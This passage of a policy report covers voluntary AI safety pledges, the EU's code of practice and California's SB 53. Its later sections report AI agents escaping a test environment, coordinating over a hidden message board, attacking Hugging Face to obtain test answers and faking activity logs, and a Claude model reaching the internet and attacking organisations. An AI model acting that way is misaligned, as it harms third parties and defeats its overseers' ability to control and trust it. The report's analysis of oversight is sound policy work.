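The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Anthropic's own policy shows that it did so in February 2026. The conclusion is more open to dispute for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because Mengesha read their frameworks as still containing firm promises to withhold unsafe models. If the reviewers are right, the leading companies met the Seoul deadline and then moved away from the most demanding promise they had made there.

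### What a scorecard can see

The 2026 index is broader than the study of the White House commitments. It grades nine companies on their safety practices in general, whether or not they promised them. Seven outside experts assessed 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and a survey of the companies. On the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points, the Future of Life Institute reports these overall grades:

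| Company | Grade | Points | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The last column comes from Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The four companies that ignored the survey took the bottom four places, probably both because companies that do little about safety have little to report and because keeping quiet lowers the grade. Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) attributes the gap between leaders and stragglers in the previous edition partly to limited disclosure.

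DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to help with cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The index gave it an F for risk assessment. Outsiders can't give credit for tests they haven't seen, but the grade doesn't prove that DeepSeek ran none.

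A company that publishes exactly how it guards its model weights makes them easier to steal, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised the White House that they would publish proof. A low score on security may therefore reflect either poor protection or legitimate secrecy. A score can also be too high, because a company can earn points for a well-written policy that its staff ignore. Wang and colleagues used only what companies chose to publish, and excluded leaks and press reports. They considered this fair because each company controls its own score, but it also means that a company can raise its score by publishing more, without changing its practices.

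The index has further weaknesses. Its reviewers decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute publishes only their average grades, whereas Wang and colleagues published a justification for every point. The Institute is a campaign group, and Axios notes that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, even though their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This is a fair objection for ordinary business use, but it doesn't address the risk from customers who want no controls.

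Even so, the grades probably don't just reflect a hostile panel. The campaigners based their complaint about weakened pause promises partly on the companies' own published documents. Wang and colleagues, who used a different method and asked narrower questions, also found large gaps between the best and worst companies. Neither group could take account of OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, which is the kind of conduct a safety pledge is supposed to produce.

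### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest pledge began in September 2026, when King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland, to discuss whether they could agree on principles for the technology. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions, then ran confidential talks on the text and published ten principles on 4 December, at a reception in Buckingham Palace.

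It is unclear who signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia were among the developers to "sign on". But Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists these four companies only as participants, along with Microsoft, Amazon and people from government, universities and charities. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, describes a five-page document with no list of signatories. OpenAI's George Osborne said that "we welcome" the principles, which is weaker than promising to follow them.

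The drafting is just as unclear. LaCasse says Ditchley wrote the text, while Ditchley says it facilitated talks in which the text evolved. The King mentioned "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but the talks were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which company objected to what, or whether anything stronger was dropped.

Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten headings. One is "Prudence at the frontier is common sense", which a company is unlikely to admit breaching. Others hold that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design" and that people should share its benefits and burdens fairly. Some of the detail is more concrete. According to Faisal, a human must make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or freedom. Thesis9 adds that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved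 in the most serious decisions about health, justice, education or security. An inspector could check whether a particular hospital or court did these things. But hospitals, courts and armies would have to do most of the complying, rather than the companies that took part in the talks.

No public body checks compliance, and there are no penalties. Ditchley says it did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about human values. The King seemed to want something more practical, and ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports his hope for "more rapid and practical implementation" and his warning that there is little time to lose.

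A public statement can still be useful, because campaigners and journalists can quote it when a company behaves differently. This works much better when the company has committed by name to a specific action. The 2023 White House commitments were vague, but they had named signatories and enough content for researchers to extract 30 indicators. The Dumfries House Principles give outsiders less to check than those commitments did, and they also call for less than the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for outside auditors.

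### Do pledges delay laws or prepare the ground for them?

One objection to pledges is that they delay legislation, since a government that has just announced a deal with industry is under less pressure to pass a law. Wang and colleagues also warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action while a company changes nothing. The American record fits the worry about delay. The White House promised in 2023 to pursue bipartisan legislation, but Congress has still not passed a comprehensive AI law, and the voluntary commitments have now served as a stopgap for more than three years. They outlasted Biden's executive order on AI, which did impose duties on developers but which a later administration rescinded. The commitments may have survived because they require so little of companies.

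Companies may also use a pledge to look responsible while they resist binding rules. The index's reviewers found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' positions on legislation. But this doesn't show that Congress would have acted without the pledges, and California and New York both passed laws on frontier models while the White House commitments were in force.

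Defenders of pledges see them as a trial run for law. Their best example is safety frameworks, which began as a voluntary practice and by the end of 2025 were part of the EU's code of practice and of laws in California and New York. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an emerging global convergence. California's requirement took effect in January 2026, about 28 months after Anthropic published its first framework. Legislators could work from existing documents and see that companies were able to produce them.

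Laws also influenced what companies did voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute observed that five leading companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. A law can therefore strengthen a practice that began voluntarily, but it can also preserve the practice's faults, because a company required to follow a framework it writes itself can still write a weak one.

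The evidence supports the view that pledges served as a trial run for legislation better than the claim that they held it back, but only for promises specific enough to copy into a statute. A general commitment to "protect children" would be of little use to most legislators. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state a precise goal and what would count as meeting it, fit each company's business, and require public proof, such as a report six months after signing. In *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility* (2023), the Partnership on AI welcomed the White House's announcement but wanted civil society and academics to help turn the promises into practical safeguards. The Partnership, whose members include AI companies and non-profits, was then drafting shared protocols for releasing large models and intended them "to complement, not replace" regulation.

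Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety pledges. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, promised to assess their models' safety before release and to keep testing them afterwards. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025, which added a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields. Chinese law already requires security assessments before many public AI services launch, but these deal mainly with content and ordinary security. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to also require developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain safety frameworks.

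## The European Union's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice gives company safety frameworks a legal role. The EU's AI Act imposes broad duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the code describes in detail how a developer can meet them. The code is the most formal case of co-design so far. Independent experts wrote it, officials ran the process, and developers met separately with the experts.

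### What the AI Act requires and what signing changes

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. A developer that offers such a model in the EU generally has to document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which come specifically from those models' abilities, could significantly affect the EU and could spread widely through products built on the models.

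Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), a developer can show compliance by following the code, by following a European technical standard once a suitable one exists, or by using "alternative adequate means". Signing brings less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show by other means that it meets them.

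This is the main difference from the White House commitments of 2023, which placed no duties on companies that stayed out. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also announced in *Participate in the drawing-up of the first General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that it would write common rules itself if the code proved inadequate. Developers who disliked the code therefore could not expect to escape regulation by letting it fail.

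### How the experts drafted the code

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, invited applications in the summer of 2024 from developers, other businesses, campaign groups, copyright holders and academics. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September. The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to draft the code, as Euronews (2025) reported. They served as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, three of which covered safety and security.

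The chairs combined the participants' comments into a draft, collected comments on it in meetings and in writing, and then revised it. Participants had two weeks to send written comments. Developers could join the working groups like everyone else, but also had separate workshops with the chairs. The AI Office promised to share the minutes of these workshops with all participants.

The first draft came out on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December. The third followed on 11 March 2025, when the Commission still expected a final text in May. The Commission published the final code on 10 July, ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May and just over three weeks before the duties it explains began to apply. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance.

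### What changed between the drafts

The clearest example of developers' influence concerns discrimination. Under the second draft, developers would have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including large-scale illegal discrimination, but could choose whether to consider additional risks. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for discrimination to become optional, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, for which two campaign groups obtained the companies' confidential lobby papers. The third draft moved discrimination to the optional list.

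The final text is slightly stronger than that. Signatories must consider discrimination when they list possible risks, but they only have to treat it as systemic if they conclude from their own analysis that it meets the definition. All signatories must treat four other risks as systemic.

The copyright rules changed in a similar way. An earlier draft required developers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they got from others. Google and Microsoft objected that the proposed copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof. In the third draft, developers only had to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about the data. A ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model also became a duty to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

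The timing and shared wording are good evidence that the companies coordinated and got what they asked for, but they don't prove that lobbying was the only cause. The chairs had a legal reason to move the item, because the Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the most advanced abilities, and much weaker systems can discriminate too. The companies also only had to argue convincingly that discrimination belonged elsewhere, not that it was harmless.

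The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also drops performance indicators, and the chairs told participants not to expect any in the final version. They strengthened the reporting duties instead. The AI Office will therefore have more reporting to read, but it and other outsiders will have fewer fixed measures for judging compliance.

### Which models the safety chapter covers

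The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two apply to all developers of general-purpose models, and the third applies to developers of the most advanced models. In July 2025, the chairs gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of these models. Their statement appears before the full text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

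The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. The chairs wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these duties. But they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, as large training runs become more common. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures other than computing power, and give developers a quick way to argue that a model above the threshold is not among the most advanced.

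### What the safety chapter requires

A signatory starts by writing a safety framework, much as several of these companies had already done voluntarily. The framework must cover four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. For each danger, the company defines measurable tiers of risk based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also describe the safeguards needed at each tier and estimate when one of its models will first reach a higher tier than any before it.

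The company can change its framework, but it must record how and why, and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. At least once a year after a model's release, it must assess whether the framework is good enough and whether staff have followed it.

Before release, the company tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the possible harms are, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin in case its tests miss something or its safeguards fail. If the risks aren't acceptable, it must not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced them.

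This is firmer on paper than Anthropic's current policy, which lets the company carry on in a close race. How much firmer it is in practice depends on what counts as "acceptable", and each company writes and must justify its own criteria. An official can dispute the justification, but the company doesn't need the AI Office's approval before it releases a model.

The company puts the justification in a model report, which the AI Office should receive by the time the model goes on the market. The report must also describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, the safeguards and their limits, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. For each relevant test, the company includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that officials can check the company's interpretation of the results.

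A company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends a shorter version straight away and the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. So a model may be on sale for three weeks before officials see all the evidence. A company normally updates the report for its most capable models every six months.

The chapter also provides for independent evaluators, who must not depend on the company for money, operations or management. The company must include their available reports in its model report, or explain which exception allowed it to do without them. After release, it must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days. These are much better terms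 than the outside group ARC had when it tested GPT-4. The company still selects the evaluators, though it must publish its criteria, and it can skip this step for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed.

Security measures must protect against insiders, which can include AI models, and against outside groups with about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to €1 million to spend on an attack. Two months before the code came out, Anthropic had dropped sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard, so the code may require more protection against insiders than the company's framework did. A company doesn't have to protect a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download.

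A company must report a serious incident within a few days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that its model contributed to it.

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

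The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The public gets much less information, because companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information.

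### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral, along with smaller companies such as Cohere and Aleph Alpha. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Its signature is not yet much reassurance about safety, because the chapter requires the link between thresholds and release decisions that the AI Safety Index's reviewers could not find at xAI. Mistral signed the whole code, yet the reviewers were still asking it to publish a full framework in 2026. It may have sent one to the AI Office, but outsiders can't check.

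Meta refused to sign the code. In a confidential paper quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, it had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. Its top lobbyist said in early 2025 that the company would not sign unless the text changed significantly. Google also expressed doubts about taking part but eventually signed.

A voluntary code gives large developers bargaining power, because officials need their signatures. One campaigner told the investigators that the code would be "a joke" if the big companies didn't sign, and expected the drafters to give developers enough to get them to sign, but not everything they wanted. The outcome roughly matched this prediction, since nearly all the leading Western developers signed and Meta found the concessions insufficient.

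### Complaints from both sides

Campaigners argued that developers had privileged access to the people writing the code. Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner LobbyControl found that 15 American companies were on the reported invitation list for the developers' workshops, nearly half the total. About 350 other organisations could not attend. Participants said the AI Office never circulated the minutes it had promised.

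In the larger meetings, participants could not unmute themselves or post comments. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office usually considered the ten most popular. Campaign groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible. The timing matters more than the number of workshops, because a text is much easier to influence before its main choices are settled.

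The groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and another, the think tank CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft as paying corporate members. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman. These links alone don't show that anyone altered the text. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised comments. Summaries can still affect which arguments the drafters notice. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

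The complaints continued until the end. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, June 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access in the final stage. According to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), some participants praised the process for including so many people, but said its speed and technical difficulty made it hard to take part. A company with a large policy team could meet short deadlines far more easily than a charity with one person on the subject.

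Developers had the opposite complaint. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Google and Microsoft argued in lobby papers, and Meta argued in public, that the draft went beyond the Act and would hold back innovation. The American government backed them through its mission to the EU, which wrote to the Commission that the code was too burdensome and pushed for a pause in applying the Act.

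The European Commission defended the separate workshops by saying that the code is mainly for developers, and that the workshops were in addition to the working groups, where all participants could comment on the content. There is good reason to consult developers closely, since they know best whether a test or a security measure is practical, but that doesn't explain why the other participants couldn't read the minutes. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised critics who feared heavy regulation that the code would not create "any extra burden".

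The chairs of the safety chapter responded to both sides in a statement, saying they had taken comments from developers, civil society and independent experts, and had faced difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. They considered the result the best framework of its kind in the world. They also asked that the duties apply to only a handful of companies, which partly addresses the complaint about burden, because a small company with an ordinary model would have no systemic-risk duties.

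Judging by the final text, developers' influence varied by subject. They won clear concessions on discrimination and copyright, but the safety chapter still includes access for outside evaluators, unredacted reports and short deadlines for reporting incidents, which companies probably wouldn't have volunteered. One non-profit representative said that the industry resisted the copyright rules much harder than it resisted outside evaluation and risk reduction. Copyright affects the data that all these companies train on, whereas many of them had already accepted some version of the safety measures in their own frameworks.

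### What the AI Office has done with its powers

For the first year, the AI Office could only receive developers' documents and talk with them about their duties, in what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand information, test models, order companies to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

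The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, did not change the duties for general-purpose models or the date enforcement began. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. It also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

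The Office began enforcement with few staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in its evaluation unit. A year earlier, the chairs had called for 100 in the AI safety unit alone, and for better pay and faster hiring to compete with Britain's AI Security Institute. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, as the chairs had recommended, and a tool for complaints.

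The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

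Two incidents that summer made the security questions urgent. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over specific incidents.

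Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November, the Commission asked for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

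In an open letter, three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check what companies say about themselves, including their claims about computing power and test results. They pointed out that the strictest duties rely on these claims. The Office already has the legal right to test models, so the main obstacle is probably a lack of staff and expertise.

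On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Any investigation will have to address whether the Act covers the two incidents. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption applies because both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The code is clearer: OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. But the Commission can impose fines only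 for breaking the Act, so if the lawyers are right, the two companies may have broken a promise in the code that nobody can enforce.

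## California's frontier AI law and the state laws that followed

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law written for frontier models. The state legislature passed it a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws, which take effect in January 2027. All three require large developers to publish safety frameworks.

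### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations in training and cost over $100 million to train. The computing threshold was ten times the level at which the EU presumes a model is among the most advanced.

The vetoed bill would have required developers to give their safety plans to the state attorney general, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held a developer liable if a model it directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and the developer would have had to be able to shut such a model down. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, adds that developers would have had to assess whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure,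 and to hire outside auditors every year. They would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*.

The bill also created a state regulator, the Board of Frontier Models, and put duties on companies that supply computing power. These provisions, along with the audits and liability, covered much of what the 2023 open letter had asked governments to do.

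Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argued that most of the bill simply required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. This fairly describes the safety plans, but the bill's audits, shutdown duty and liability went well beyond the White House commitments of 2023.

OpenAI's leaders and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1047. The Chamber later said the bill would have stifled innovation and threatened California's place as the industry's global hub. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Newsom that the risks were "hypothetical". Anthropic first asked for changes, then told Newsom in an August 2024 letter that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The State Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9 on 28 August, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

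Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored how people use a model and would apply strict standards even to basic functions, whether or not the setting was high-risk.

The veto's objection to regulating models by size is reasonable, since a small specialised model can be dangerous too. But Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies only to models that take enormous computing power to train. The cost to companies probably explains more of the veto. The Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) stresses near the start that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and SB 53 requires much less of them than SB 1047 would have.

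### "Trust but verify"

Newsom then convened a group of experts on frontier models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025 and summed up its approach as "trust but verify".

Under this approach, the state trusts companies to design their own safety measures because they know the most about their models, but it makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies ways to check it. The disclosures also help legislators decide what stricter rules should require. The group recommended third-party assessments and whistleblower protections. It didn't endorse any bill, as Senator Scott Wiener acknowledged.

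Senator Scott Wiener already had a modest bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and a public computing service for researchers. On 9 July he added transparency rules for the largest developers, as his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced. The bill's official sponsors were three advocacy groups: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Developers therefore didn't write the bill, but they had two months to press for changes.

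The July version of the bill still required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed them before the final vote. They also removed the attorney general's power to update the law's definitions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, so the Department of Technology can now only recommend changes to the legislature.

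Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had argued in an August letter to Newsom that California should accept compliance with federal or European rules instead.

### What SB 53 requires

The law sets two tiers of developers. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Developers in the lower tier have to publish a basic report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents. Most of the other duties apply only to large frontier developers.

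A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also arise in one of certain ways, such as a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any significant change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

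The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that companies only have to say whether and how they manage these risks. The state doesn't prescribe what a good framework contains. A cautious company that makes demanding promises can therefore face more legal trouble than a careless one that doesn't, because the state can punish companies for breaking their promises.

Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report that covers topics such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments in the report and state how much outside evaluators were involved. In addition, it must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, which are not made public.

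Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of incident count:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
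- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The whistleblower rules forbid retaliation against staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must offer an anonymous way to raise concerns. But the protection against retaliation covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the group. An engineer on another team who discovers a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

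A large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek one, according to the law firm O'Melveny. For the smallest company in the upper tier, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and it is a far smaller share for the leading developers. The EU's maximum fine for comparable companies is 3% of annual revenue.

SB 53 left out SB 1047's shutdown duty, annual audits, special liability and Board of Frontier Models. It also gave developers 15 days to report incidents, instead of 72 hours. John Bailey defends this lighter approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He thinks mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

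The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation is less satisfied. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), it points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, tips from staff and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom's own verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

### The breach that nobody had to report

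Leading companies published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. It is harder to tell whether they have met their other duties, partly because the state keeps the internal-use summaries confidential and doesn't have to publish its first annual overview of incidents until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

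The hearing was about a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models the month before. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of two models, one of them unreleased, without internet access and with their usual safeguards switched off. Agents built on these models found an unknown software flaw, got online and attacked Hugging Face to get the test answers. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board and used it to coordinate, and that 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

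A state emergency official told the hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had reached a similar but more tentative conclusion. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require physical harm or enormous damage, and the breach caused neither. The fourth, deception, applies only if several conditions are met.

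When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden their actions. METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so the deception condition now looks easier to meet. The test also probably wasn't designed to provoke deception, since OpenAI wanted to see how well the models could hack inside a closed environment. The hardest condition to meet is that an incident must demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk. A company could argue that breaking into systems to cheat on a test falls far short of demonstrating a greater risk of 50 deaths.

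So a developer may have to understand an incident fully before it knows whether it must report it, even though reports are meant to help the government understand what happened. Arnold and Llerena want developers to report unexpected events and events that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking or expose a security failure, even when nobody has been hurt. They also want to give a public agency limited power to update the definition, and to see more attention given to unreleased models, which companies may run with fewer safeguards.

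A spokesperson for the emergency office defended the narrow scope by saying that SB 53 isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a poor defence in this case, because the developer lost control of hundreds of agents and learned of their attack from the victim. Leaving out minor incidents is still sensible as a general rule, since too many minor reports would make the important ones hard to find.

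Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. The bill's audits would have started in 2026, but no one can know whether an auditor would have noticed the weak test environment in time. The clearer loss is outside investigators' access to the company. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, could investigate only because OpenAI gave them access. They agreed to examine just 18 days of activity and not to judge the company's safeguards or its response. An auditor with a legal mandate would have had less reason to accept such terms.

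The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported in August that OpenAI had asked for a stronger SB 53.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped.

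The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 may still play a part, because unfair-competition claims can be based on breaches of other laws. But the state didn't need a special AI law to bring its biggest case against a frontier developer, which lends some support to those who said in 2023 that ordinary consumer protection law could provide much of the regulation needed.

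According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to Bonta's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Incident reporting had not brought this out. The complaint accuses the company of otherwise answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. The state still has to prove these allegations in court. Johnson (2026) asked OpenAI for comment but had received no reply when *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* was published.

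### What the Carnegie report wants California to fix

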